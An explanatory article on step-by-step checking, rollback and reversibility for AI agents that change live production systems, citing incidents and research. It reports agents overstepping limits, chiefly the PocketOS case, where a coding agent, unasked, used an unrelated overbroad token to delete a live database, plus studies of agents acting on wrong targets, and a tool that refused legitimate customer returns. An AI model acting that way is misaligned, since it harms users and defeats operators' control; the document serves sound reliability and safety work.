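# Step-by-step checking and rollback when automated agents change live systems

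## What an agent does when it changes a running system

Step-by-step checking and rollback is a method for changing a computer system while people are using it. The engineer or agent making the change applies it to a small part of the system first, measures whether that part still works, and restores its earlier state if it does not. Engineers developed the method to guard against their own mistakes. It now matters for agents too, which are programs that choose and carry out actions by themselves. Most agents today are language models connected to tools such as a command line. Companies have begun to let them restart failed programs, move traffic between data centres and change settings, often during a fault.

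A live system (engineers also say "production") is one that people are using while somebody changes it, so a mistake reaches them at once. Google's reliability engineers found that changes to live systems cause roughly 70% of outages, according to O'Reilly's *Introduction* to how the company runs large services.

In a test environment a failure stays inside. In production a wrong action by an agent can disrupt a service widely and immediately, and the agent's speed lets the damage spread faster than a human operator's mistake would, as Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, warn in their account of Google's own agents. (SRE is site reliability engineering, the trade of keeping large services running.)

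Test copies also resemble live systems less than people hope. In March 2026, engineers at MIT released a change to the university's online learning site after senior colleagues had reviewed it carefully. The change added a record-counting query that was thought to be efficient. But the data and load on the live database differed substantially from anything the engineers had tried, and the query used so much disk space that the database stopped processing new transactions. The outage lasted three hours and 35 seconds (MIT, 2026). A live system may also be running several versions of its own code. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* (Walcer, Guliani and colleagues) describes how Google engineers removed a field from a payments database in 2022 after deleting every use of it from the code. Customers could not pay because one rarely updated part of the system was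 still running the old code.

To tell whether a change has helped, an agent needs measurements of whether the system is doing its job, called health signals. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* recommends four above all others. Latency is the time a request takes, traffic is how many requests arrive, errors are the share that fail, and saturation is how full the system's scarcest resource is. For example, an online shop's order service might run 200 identical copies of one program, called replicas, which share 10,000 requests a second. On a normal day 0.1% of requests fail, which is ten failures a second across the service, or an average of one every 20 seconds at each replica.

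These numbers can mislead a program that acts on them. If the database starts refusing connections, requests fail very quickly, so average latency may improve while the service is failing. An average can also hide slow requests. The mean can be 0.1 seconds even when 1% of requests take five seconds, which at the order service means 100 slow requests every second. And the same measurement can be a symptom or a cause depending on the team, as when slow database reads are the problem for the database engineer and the reason another engineer's website is slow.

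### How the platform carries out a change

An agent rarely changes all 200 replicas itself. Many services run on a desired-state system, a platform that takes a description of the state to reach and keeps moving the system towards it. Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, is the best-known example. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares this to a thermostat, which switches equipment on and off to bring a room closer to the temperature a person has set. In Kubernetes, the setting is a written record that specifies the version, the options and the number of replicas, here 200. Small programs called controllers continuously compare the record with what is running and correct any difference. If an agent deletes a replica directly, a controller starts another, so the agent has to change the record to make a lasting change.

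When the agent edits the record, Kubernetes replaces the replicas in a rolling update. It starts some new replicas, waits until they are ready, stops some old ones, and repeats. The defaults in Kubernetes' *Update a Deployment Without Downtime* allow up to 25% more replicas than the record specifies and up to 25% to be unavailable, so the order service can briefly have 250 replicas, old and new together, and should keep at least 150 available. An agent can pause the update partway or roll back to an earlier revision. Kubernetes keeps ten old revisions by default.

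The agent cannot tell from any of this whether the change was good. The command that edits the record returns as soon as Kubernetes accepts the edit, but replacing the replicas may take minutes. Kubernetes then checks whether the new replicas start and report that they are ready, which is a much weaker test than whether customers can place orders. If an update makes no progress for ten minutes, Kubernetes marks it as stalled and keeps retrying. The Kubernetes reference page for version 1.34 mentions automatic rollback only as a future feature. An update can count as complete if every replica starts properly, even if together they then overload the database.

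### The basic loop

So the agent, or the software around it, has to supply the judgement that the platform leaves out. The work has eight steps.

1. Choose an action. The agent picks a change that should deal with the fault and that somebody could reverse. This guards against the mistake that has no way back.
2. Save a way back. The agent records the present state in a checkpoint from which it can restore that state later. Without one, the old setting may turn out to be lost just when it is needed.
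3. Check. Immediately before acting, the agent confirms that it has the right target, that its permissions cover the change, and that the system is still in the condition it diagnosed. A diagnosis can go stale in a minute if an engineer or another program is working on the same fault.
4. Apply the change to a small part. Engineers call this part the canary, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. A bad change then hurts a few users instead of all of them.
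5. Measure. The agent compares the canary's health signals with those of an unchanged part of the system over the same minutes. This catches harm that nobody predicted, and it separates harm done by the change from a general bad spell.
6. Keep or undo. If the canary is healthy, the change goes on to a larger part and the agent measures again. If not, the agent performs a rollback, returning the affected part to its recorded state. Failed repairs otherwise pile up, and the next attempt starts from a state that nobody has examined.
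7. Confirm. Once the change is everywhere, the agent waits and watches, because an alert can clear for a few minutes and come back.
8. Escalate if needed. When the agent has run out of safe options, or an undo has itself failed, it stops and hands the decision to a person. This guards against a program that goes on trying things.

Google's AI Operator acts, waits a set time, investigates again if the alert persists, and hands over to an engineer when it cannot find the cause.

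Repairs need step-by-step checking and rollback as much as new features do. During a fifteen-minute YouTube outage in 2016, engineers tried to relieve the system by shedding load and set off a cascading failure, in which each part that breaks overloads the next. Around the same time, the team sent a change to YouTube's caching settings everywhere at once because they were "pretty sure" about it, and it disabled the service for 13 minutes. Walcer and colleagues conclude that a canary would have stopped the caching change before it spread worldwide.

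Checking each step takes time, which can prolong an outage. Walcer and colleagues hold that the risk of a repair should match the severity of the outage, and that when everything is already broken, people can make an informed decision to skip the standard procedure. But most alerts do not mean that everything is broken, and an unchecked change to a service that is only slow can make it much worse.

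### Where the method comes from

The earliest precursor of this kind of rollback is the database transaction, which computer scientists worked out in the 1970s. A bank transfer takes money from one account and adds it to another. If the machine fails between the two operations, the database uses its log to undo the first, so that either both happen or neither does. This works because the database controls all the data involved and can hide unfinished work from other users. In a live service, however, customers use the system while it is half-changed, and an email sent during the change can't be recalled.

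Autonomic computing added the idea that a system could repair itself. IBM launched the programme in 2001, alarmed that software was becoming too complex for people to manage. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) describes a manager program that monitors a component, analyses what it observes, plans a response and executes it, drawing on shared knowledge throughout. In the paper's example, an upgrade to an accounting system adds five new modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find faulty output from three of them, and the system immediately reverts to its old version. Another program then examines the logs and the dependencies between modules to find the one module responsible. This practice of restoring service before diagnosing the fault has lasted. Kephart and Chess also thought it virtually impossible to build a test system as large and complex as a real one,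 and suggested trying new components in the live system, alongside trusted ones doing similar work.

Around the same time, David Patterson and colleagues at Berkeley and Stanford were developing recovery-oriented computing, which assumes failures will happen and concentrates on recovering from them quickly. Availability is the average time between failures divided by the sum of that time and the average time to repair. A service that runs for 1,000 hours between failures and needs one hour to recover is available 99.9% of the time. Cutting recovery time to six minutes raises availability to 99.99%, the same gain as making failures ten times rarer, and is often much easier.

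Companies that ship software constantly developed staged release, in which they send a new version to a small share of users, watch for problems, and then widen the share. O'Reilly's *Introduction* describes Google's method as progressive rollout, quick and accurate detection of problems, and safe rollback, all automated because people grow tired and inattentive when doing repetitive work.

In all of these traditions, somebody wrote the procedure down before a machine ran it, and could test it. That can't be assumed with language-model agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition that distinguishes agents from traditional software by their ability to adapt to under-specified instructions. An agent told to clear a latency alert composes a new sequence of commands, and quite possibly nobody has ever run those commands in that order. The sequence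 can be unsafe even if each command is familiar and well tested. For example, restarting half the replicas and removing the spare ones are both routine, but doing both within a minute may leave too few replicas to carry the traffic.

Engineers improvise too, and the same checks help them, but an agent improvises quickly and perhaps in many places at once. If nobody can test the exact sequence of actions in advance, more of the protection has to operate while the sequence runs. Some researchers have returned to transactions to provide this protection. In *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), for example, repair agents follow a rule called Transactional No-Regression.

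### Raising a connection limit from 50 to 80

Suppose the order service becomes slow and a latency alert fires. The agent finds requests queueing inside the replicas. A request needs a database connection to read or write an order, but each replica may hold at most 50 connections, and all 50 are busy. The agent proposes raising the limit to 80.

The proposal to change the connection pool settings is sensible. GitLab's *Database Connection Pool Saturation*, a guide for on-call engineers, notes that any wait for a connection adds directly to request time. It accepts changing the settings as the likely remedy once the engineer has ruled out a traffic surge, abuse and relevant errors, and the evidence points to ordinary demand. But slow queries can also fill the pool, as can a bug that leaves connections open after the work is done.

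Each replica has 50 connections and receives 50 requests a second. The number of connections it needs is the request rate multiplied by the average time each request holds one, so 50 are enough as long as that average stays below one second. If the average rises to 1.2 seconds, each replica needs 60 connections and the queue grows. The table gives the capacity of the whole service, with holding times invented for illustration.

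| Limit per replica | Time a request holds a connection | Capacity, requests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 seconds | 8,333 |
| 80 | 1.2 seconds | 13,333 |
| 80 | 2.4 seconds | 6,667 |

The service needs 10,000. In the middle row, the database has spare capacity, perhaps because each request keeps its connection open while it waits for a payment company to respond. Adding connections then solves the problem.

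In the last row, the database was already the bottleneck before the change. All 200 replicas share it, and the new limit raises the number of connections they can open from 10,000 to 16,000. Halfway through a rolling update, 200 new replicas and 50 old ones could open 18,500. Throughput rises with the number of connections until the server's resources are all in use, then falls. PostgreSQL wiki's *Number Of Database Connections* calls this point the "knee". Past it, queries compete for locks, memory and disk, and the processor spends its time switching between them. The same 10,000 transactions usually finish sooner when run 20 at a time than 500 at a time. In the example, the extra competition doubles the holding time and leaves the service with less capacity than before the repair.

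The system can then get worse without any further change. *Scaling PostgreSQL to power 800 million ChatGPT users* (Zhang, 2026) describes how this happened in several serious incidents at OpenAI. Queries slowed down, requests timed out, and the retries added load to a database that was already failing. Each of OpenAI's database instances on Microsoft's Azure cloud also accepts at most 5,000 connections, and sudden surges of new connections have reached that limit. The example assumes that the order service's database accepts every connection the replicas open.

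This is a good test of the loop because a small trial may not reveal the danger. Raising the limit on one replica adds 30 possible connections to 10,000, an increase of 0.3%. That replica will probably speed up even if the database is struggling, because it now gets a larger share of the database's capacity at the expense of the other 199 replicas.

Something similar happened in September 2025 at Clerk, a company that handles sign-in for other companies' apps. According to Clerk's *Postmortem* (2025), each of its many containers (comparable to replicas) closed and reopened its database connections every 15 minutes. The database could handle one container doing this. After the cloud provider automatically upgraded the database, the containers gradually began reconnecting at the same time, and customers' requests started to fail. Clerk measured its connections only once every 60 seconds, too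 seldom to show a burst that lasted a few seconds. The engineers froze new releases as a precaution, but this made the problem worse because each release had been staggering the reconnections. They asked the provider about undoing the upgrade, but it was unwilling. They found the cause on the fourth day and fixed the problem by adding a random delay to the reconnections.

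## Choosing an action that can be undone

An agent that raises the order service's connection limit from 50 to 80 can set it back to 50 if the change makes matters worse, but an agent that deletes the order database to clear a fault may be unable to recover the data. An agent has to tell these cases apart before it acts, and two recent papers propose ways to sort actions by what it takes to undo them.

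### Classes of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four classes:

- An action with no effect on the world only reads something, such as a file or a database record.
- A reversible action has an exact inverse. If *a* is the action and *a*⁻¹ the inverse, doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world as it was. Creating a file and deleting it again is an example.
- A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action can reach an acceptable state. The agent can cancel a booked ticket for a fee, or send a correction after a mistaken email.
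- An irreversible action has no compensation, or none at a bearable cost. Deleting the only copy of some data is irreversible.

The paper calls the first class "idempotent", which is confusing because engineers normally use that word for an action that has the same result no matter how many times it runs. Setting the limit to 80 is idempotent in that sense, but it still changes the system.

The central result is that once an agent has taken a wrong compensable action, no planning can avoid the need to compensate for it, and a wrong irreversible action can't be fully corrected. This follows directly from the definitions, but it means that a more capable model can't reduce the compensation required or the remaining damage after the event. Better tools can help, and so can leaving the irreversible steps until last.

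Zhai and colleagues also rate a task by the share of available tools that fall into the first two classes. A task with 20 tools, 19 of them harmless to reverse, would score 0.95 even if the twentieth tool deletes databases, so the score can be a poor guide to danger.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five levels. The extra level, R3, covers damage that somebody can repair but that the agent cannot repair alone.

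| Level | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading the number of open connections |
| R1, restorable | The agent puts back the exact earlier state | Editing a private settings file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost | Charging a card, which a refund can make up for |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Revoking an engineer's access |
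| R4, irreversible | Nothing suffices | Sending customers' addresses to a stranger |

Each level has a suggested limit on what an agent may do alone, from acting freely at R0 to acting only with a person's authorisation at R4.

Exact restoration, the test for R1, requires that somebody recorded the earlier state in full, that the agent already has the authority to restore it without another person's help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. An agent might learn from an audit log that a limit used to be 50 but lack permission to reset it.

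The third requirement is hard to meet in a live system, because customers act on its state all day. If an agent wrongly cuts a price from £40 to £4, it can restore the old price in a second, but some people will already have ordered at £4.

An agent can't tell from a command's name alone whether it changes data or can be fully undone. In SQLite, a small database system, an agent can create a table and then drop it, and the database is logically as it was. But if the table uses the AUTOINCREMENT option, which numbers new rows automatically, the same two steps leave an empty internal table behind. Even a SELECT query, which normally just reads data, can call a function that changes data.

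An action's class also depends on who takes it. If an agent uses `kubectl delete rolebinding` to remove the Kubernetes rule that grants its own permissions, it can't restore the rule, though an administrator could do so in a minute. The class also depends on who has seen the result. If an agent uses `git push` to upload code containing a password to a public repository, removing the code later doesn't remove the password from copies other people have made.

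When a call has several effects, Waghmare and Sufi classify it by the worst one, and they treat any call their rules don't cover as R4. That is the right default, because an agent with a command line can always write a call that nobody has listed.

### How far to trust the labels

Someone still has to assign a level to each tool. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels, with AI assistance, for 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They labelled 333 tools R0. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115 R4 and only 31 R1. These are counts of tools, so they don't show how often agents take irreversible actions.

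MCP lets a tool's supplier attach hints, for example that the tool only reads or that it may destroy something. The researchers translated these hints into levels and compared them with their own labels for the 481 tools with comparable hints they could find. The levels differed for 118 tools, about a quarter. Usually the hints gave the higher level, and the only harm from that is an unnecessary question to a person. But ten tools labeled R4 carried a read-only hint. The hints also can't express compensation, so all 13 comparable R2 tools necessarily got the wrong level.

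The draft labels may be wrong too. Sufi rated 148 tools from a sample of 150, and 75 of the ratings matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. The sample included every tool the draft labelled R1, but Sufi rated only two tools R1. Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about outside observers and about who could perform the recovery. Sufi is a co-author and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them, so the comparison doesn't measure the accuracy of either set. It still suggests that people are too quick to claim "the agent can put this back exactly".

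Finer classes did not reduce interruptions when Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs and counted the calls at which a rule would have required a person's approval. Over 1,209 harmless runs, their rule required 1,904 approvals. A plain rule that requires approval for every write and no reads would have required 1,895. Both come to about 1.6 approvals per run.

Their rule did better on runs in which an attacker had planted instructions for the agent. The researchers could trace 29 successful attacks to a particular action. Their rule would have stopped that action in all 29 cases, while the plain rule would have stopped it in 18. All 11 extra cases depend on treating web browsing as a possible way for data to leak.

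The runs all came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doing simulated office, banking, travel and customer-service work, and none involved repairing a server. Replaying the runs also can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, or whether the person asked would have answered sensibly. So the study supports making recovery assumptions explicit, but it doesn't show whether doing so prevents harm.

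### Searching for the way back

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for a sequence of undo steps before it lets an agent act. A person first writes down, for each tool, which other tool undoes it and under what conditions. When the agent proposes a series of calls, the program works backwards from the last one, finding an undo step for each call and checking any conditions against the current records.

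Each undo step gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse keeps the confidence that its human author gave it. For a compensation, the program multiplies that confidence by one minus a loss weight, so a confidence of 0.95 and a loss weight of 0.1 give 0.855. Irreversible effects score 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program refuses the calls if that score is below 0.80. A sequence of three undo steps scoring 0.99, 0.855 and 0 therefore scores 0.

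The program never runs the undo sequence, so a pass shows only that a sequence exists, not that it would work. Kang and colleagues tested the program with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Average task reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and setting. Four of the weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 on the airline tasks. On the shop tasks, the largest model lost 0.24, and the program blocked its attempts to process returns 150 times, although returns are a common customer request.

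Even the airline gains may have little to do with the search. When the researchers restricted one model to exact inverses, the program refused nearly every change, because the airline's tools had none. The gain was still 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. A weak agent that makes many mistakes scores better if it is stopped from doing much. Also, the fact that an action can't be undone is a bad reason to refuse it when the customer has asked for it and is entitled to it.

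### The order in which to try repairs

Repairing a live system differs from customer service in that several different actions may relieve the same fault. An agent can therefore prefer the ones that cost least if the diagnosis is wrong. The classes suggest roughly this order:

| Repair | Way back | What the way back can't recover |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | None needed | Time, and any slowness the queries cause |
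| Drain traffic from the faulty part | Send the traffic back | Requests that fail if the other parts overload |
| Restart the faulty part | None, but it returns to a known starting state | Unfinished requests, data held only in memory, evidence of the fault |
| Revert a recent change | Apply the change again | Work saved in a form the old version can't read |
| Patch code or settings | Revert the patch | Whatever the untried version did in the meantime |
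| Alter stored data | Restore a saved copy | Later edits, and decisions people made on the wrong data |

The first row looks free but isn't always. The query that took down MIT's learning site only counted records.

Draining means directing requests away from a part of the system while leaving it running. It needs spare capacity elsewhere. If the agent drains 40 of the order service's 200 replicas, the other 160 receive 62.5 requests a second each instead of 50. With 50 connections each, they keep up only if a request holds its connection for less than 0.8 seconds on average, down from one second. An agent that drains replicas because requests are slow could easily overload the rest.

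A restart closes connections that a bug has left open, but they build up again if the bug is still there. It also wipes the program's memory, which may hold the best evidence of what went wrong, so the agent should save that evidence first.

Reverting comes before patching because the old version has at least handled real traffic. Raising the connection limit to 80 counts as a patch because nobody has run the service with that limit. Before trying it, the agent would look for slow queries and check for a release just before the alert. If there was one, the agent should revert it before draining or restarting anything. The usual order is a default for when the evidence doesn't point to a particular cause.

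An action that can be undone can still cause harm. For example, an agent can use `kubectl scale` to set a service's number of replicas to 0 and then back to 200, but if the service is down for two minutes in between, 1.2 million requests fail. Waghmare and Sufi therefore keep severity and permission as separate checks, which an action must pass even if it is easy to undo.

### Making a deletion recoverable

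An agent can make some destructive actions reversible by carrying them out differently. On a Linux machine, instead of deleting a file with `rm`, it could use `mv` to move the file to a holding directory, which a separate program empties after a week. If something breaks because the file is gone, the agent moves it back. Similarly, the agent can rename a database table before anyone drops it, or disable a user account before anyone deletes it.

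Moving files to a holding directory instead of deleting them delays the irreversible step until people have had time to notice a mistake. The agent must not have permission to empty that directory, or it may do so to finish the job. An agent clearing a full disk has to move the files to a different disk, since moving them within the same disk frees no space.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent (Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The fullest first-hand account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Crane, published about 30 hours later.

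The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, PocketOS's test copy, when it found that some credentials didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It needed an access token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also allowed every other operation on the account. The agent sent a single `volumeDelete` request, which removed the live data.

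Aquino (2026) interviewed Crane and reports in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* that the volume had the same name in the test and live environments. Crane was watching at the time but understood what had happened only when text messages arrived about systems going down. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, though this one fits the facts.

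The deletion also removed the backups. Crane writes that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, and that its documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes them. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the deletion spread to the backups and made them "look unavailable" to the customer. Railway also kept separate disaster backups at another site. Crane didn't know whether those could help, and spent the Saturday restoring a three-month-old copy and helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

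Secondary reports disagree about whether all the data was recovered. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* describes a three-month gap that remained after the recovery. But Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes a 27 April post in which Crane said Railway had recovered the data, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all of it back. The Deep Dive probably took the gap from Crane's first post, written before the recovery.

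The case shows how much an action's class can depend on the interface used to perform it. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had deleted the wrong volume with the same request and asked for help in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026). A Railway employee replied that deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent. Deletion through the website's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. The same deletion was therefore R1 or R2 through the dashboard and R4 through the programming interface. PocketOS's deletion turned out to be R3, because Railway's staff could undo it even though PocketOS could not.

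Under the default rule in *Can You Undo It?*, a person must approve any call that nobody has shown to be recoverable. This rule would have stopped the agent, but something outside the agent has to enforce it. Instructions to avoid destructive commands, in both Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's own project rules, did not stop it. An "are you sure?" prompt from Railway's interface wouldn't have helped much either. Commenters on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, pointed out that the agent would probably have answered yes. They thought the real fault lay in the token's permissions.

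A narrower token would have helped if the volume belonged only to the live environment. If the live and staging environments shared the volume, as the agent's reply said was possible, a staging token might still have reached it. Crane complains that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but concedes that the website didn't make the choice obvious.

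Railway's remedy doesn't depend on that question. Since the incident, Railway also waits 48 hours before carrying out deletions requested through its programming interface. Its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) explains that this way "an overeager agent can't wipe out data in a single round-trip". The delay might not have kept PocketOS running, and it only helps if somebody notices the mistake within two days. But with it, Crane could have undone the deletion that afternoon instead of rebuilding bookings by hand.

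### When the instruction is unclear

PocketOS's agent picked the wrong target and went further than its task required. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents do this. They built 69 operations tasks, such as deleting a preview route or rolling back a test release, each with one correct safe action. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to a shared or live system. A program compared the system before and after each run to identify what the agent had changed.

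Across five combinations of model and agent software, the agent acted on the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 27% to 46% of all runs. The agent took no action in many runs, and among the runs in which it did act, the rate was 56% to 68%. These rates come from a harsh test in which the researchers deliberately made most of the instructions vague, switched off requests for confirmation, and used models that were small or are now dated. They do not predict how often an agent will break a company's systems.

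The comparisons between conditions are more useful. Among runs in which the agent acted, 68% were fully correct when the instruction named a unique target, compared with 9% when it used a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several objects. Vagueness about the action lowered the share less, from 51% to 29%. Naming the exact resource is the easiest precaution for anyone giving an agent a task.

The agents were hardly more careful when a mistake would spread, acting in 64.0% of those runs compared with 65.5% of runs where it would stay contained. They overreached most on the tasks closest to live repair, doing more than necessary in 60% of runs on deployment and traffic and 77% on infrastructure, capacity and monitoring, compared with 14% to 38% on other tasks. Ji and colleagues attribute this overreach to shared controls. An agent that edits a routing table to fix one route can easily affect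 the others.

Whether an agent asks when it is unsure depends partly on the software around the model. The small model Codex-5.1-mini asked a clarifying question in 32% of runs inside OpenAI's agent program and in 10.5% inside another program, OpenCode. In OpenCode, it more often stopped after a plan or a dry run (a trial that changes nothing). Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's program gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user.

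Restricting the tools helps too. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a newer test of coding agents, also found that they changed more than the user had asked and acted before reading the files their change depended on. The patterns of misbehaviour depended more on each agent's tools than on the underlying model. Combining permission rules with purpose-built tools cut the misbehaviour by up to 52% without making the agents worse at their tasks.

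## Saving a way back, and what it cannot restore

Before an agent raises the order service's connection limit from 50 to 80, it has to record the original value so the change can be undone. Undoing a change to a single number needs little other preparation. Larger changes need more, and the methods engineers use to undo them differ in the resources they require and in what they fail to restore.

### Copies and inverse actions

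A snapshot is a copy of some state, such as a disk or a database, at one moment. By restoring it, the agent can undo its change without working out what the change did, but this also undoes everything other people have changed since the snapshot was taken. If the order service takes 20 orders a second and the agent restores a database snapshot that is an hour old, the restore erases 72,000 orders along with the agent's mistake. Restoring is also slow. At 200 megabytes a second, a 500-gigabyte database takes about 42 minutes.

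The agent can instead record an inverse action, which reverses one change without affecting the rest of the system. In *GoEx*, an early design for running language models' actions, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) have the model write an undo for each action it proposes. They concede that the undo isn't guaranteed to work. Their program records whether each one did, so that the model is wrong "at most once" about each kind of call. The undo also has to be specific, because "delete Slack messages" reverses "send a Slack message" only if it specifies how many messages to delete.

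GoEx can also test an undo before relying on it. Copying a whole database for the test would use a lot of resources, so the model generates a small one with the same structure, and GoEx runs the action and its undo there. An undo that passes this test may still fail on a live table, which can contain irregular entries that the generated data lacks.

A database can guarantee that a change is undone exactly, provided the agent makes it inside a transaction and holds the transaction open until somebody approves it. Patil and colleagues note that this performs worse, since other users may have to wait for the transaction to finish. In a live repair, the agent also can't find out how a change affects customers before committing it, because the database hides uncommitted work from other users.

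### Returning to an earlier version

On a desired-state system such as Kubernetes, the agent can restore an earlier revision of the written record and let the platform replace the replicas. This takes almost no preparation, but it requires another rolling update and restores only what the revision contains. Teams often keep settings such as a connection limit in a separate object called a ConfigMap. The rollback command doesn't change that object, so the limit could stay at 80 after an apparently successful rollback.

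A team can roll back faster if it keeps the old version running. It starts 200 new replicas beside the 200 old ones and switches the traffic over. If the new version has problems, the team can switch the traffic back within seconds. The team needs twice as many machines for as long as it wants this protection. Both sets of replicas share one database, which must now handle up to 20,000 connections instead of 10,000. Switching back leaves in place any data the new version has written.

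Feature flags are cheaper to run. A feature flag is a setting that turns one piece of code on or off while the program is running, so the agent can disable that code without a new release. But somebody must have built the flag before the fault and must keep the old code working. Ten independent flags also allow 1,024 combinations, and nobody will have tested most of them.

### Undoing several steps in reverse order

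Some tasks cross several systems, and no single snapshot or transaction covers them all. For these, engineers use the saga pattern, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed in 1987 for long-running database work. A saga divides the task into steps and gives each step a compensation. An online shop might process a £40 order like this:

1. Reserve the item. The compensation is to release it.
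2. Charge the card £40. The compensation is to refund £40.
3. Book a courier. The compensation is to cancel the booking.

If the courier refuses the booking, the program refunds the card and then releases the item. It undoes the steps in reverse order because later steps depend on earlier ones. If it released the item first, the shop could sell it to somebody else while still holding the first customer's money. The STRATUS repair agents keep their undo steps in a stack, so they also undo the latest step first.

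Unlike a database transaction, a saga lets other people see half-finished work. A second customer may have seen "sold out" and gone elsewhere, and compensation cannot undo that. The first customer sees a charge and a refund, and the shop may lose a card fee.

Compensations can fail too, so the program has to be able to retry them safely, without refunding the card twice, for example. If the request to the courier's system times out, a booking may or may not exist, so cancelling must do no harm when there is nothing to cancel. The program also has to save its progress before each step so that it can determine what to compensate after a crash. Irreversible steps, such as sending the confirmation email, should come last.

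### Keeping the way back open in a database

A change to a database's structure can make every earlier version of the program unusable. Suppose the order service stores each delivery address as one line of text, and the team wants the postcode in its own column. If the team replaces the old column in one step, the old code can no longer read the table. The rolling update also becomes dangerous, because old replicas keep running alongside new ones for several minutes.

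The safer method is to add the new form before removing the old one:

1. Add the new columns and leave the old one alone. The old code ignores the additions.
2. Release code that writes both forms and still reads the old one.
3. Copy the existing addresses into the new columns, in small batches.
4. Release code that reads the new form and still writes both.
5. When nobody has needed the old form for some time, release code that stops writing it.
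6. Remove the old column.

Until the end of step 4, the team can go back one version without losing an address. After step 5 the old column falls out of date, and step 6 destroys its contents. Before step 6, the team has to check the running code as well as the code in its repository, or it may repeat Google's 2022 payments failure.

This takes three releases instead of one, possibly spread over weeks. An agent responding to an alert should rarely start such a change, but a team may already be partway through one. The agent must check which step the team has reached before it rolls the program back.

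### Rewinding a system and replaying its users' work

Restoring a snapshot loses whatever users did after it was taken. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes a system that addresses this by intercepting each user's request before it enters the service and saving it in a separate log as a record of what the user wanted. When an operator finds a mistake, they rewind all stored state to a point before it, repair the fault, and replay the logged requests through the repaired system.

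Brown and Patterson built a working replay system for an email store. Suppose an operator installs a faulty spam filter at nine o'clock, and it deletes genuine messages until noon. Only restoring the nine o'clock snapshot would lose three hours of mail. With replay, the operator goes back to nine and corrects the filter, and the system delivers the morning's mail again, including the genuine messages that were deleted.

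Replay can produce results that conflict with what users have already seen. For example, the repaired filter may remove a message that a user has already read. Brown and Patterson track these inconsistencies during the replay and compensate for them, for example by leaving the user an explanation. They report that the prototype added little performance overhead and could keep days or weeks of recovery log on a single disk.

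Email suits this method unusually well because its users make a few standard kinds of request and tolerate delay. An online shop would be harder, because replaying a morning of orders against a corrected price list means deciding which customers get which price. Brown and Patterson's *Rewind, Repair, Replay* acknowledges that it is difficult to draw the line between changes the system can recover and those it can't. Still, the log helps even without automatic replay, because people can at least work through a list of the 72,000 lost orders.

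### Restoring the agent and restoring the world

A language-model agent has its own state, including a context that holds the instructions it has received, the commands it has run and the results it has seen. Many agent programs can return the context to an earlier point. This does not undo the agent's changes to the live system, though the two are easy to confuse.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores an agent's context and the files in its working directory together. The program saves a checkpoint of both each time the model is about to make a decision. If the agent gets stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a short note about what went wrong. The program restores the files and context to that point, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

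The researchers tested this on 82 engineering tasks with GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model. They also removed one part at a time:

| What happened when the agent was stuck | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| It carried on from where it was | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| No note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |

Agents did worse when a rewind restored their context but not their files than when they had no rewind at all. This is probably because the restored context no longer matches the files. For example, it may show a settings file as unchanged even though the agent rewrote that file during the abandoned attempt.

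One task shows what a partial rewind can save. The agent had to repair an astronomy library and catalogue some test files, six of them deliberately malformed. It ran the catalogue program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the six with valid files. When the agent carried on, it made new malformed files, but they didn't match the originals. When it restarted from the beginning, it recovered the files but lost its repairs to the library, and it failed on all 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, it went back to just before the catalogue step and passed.

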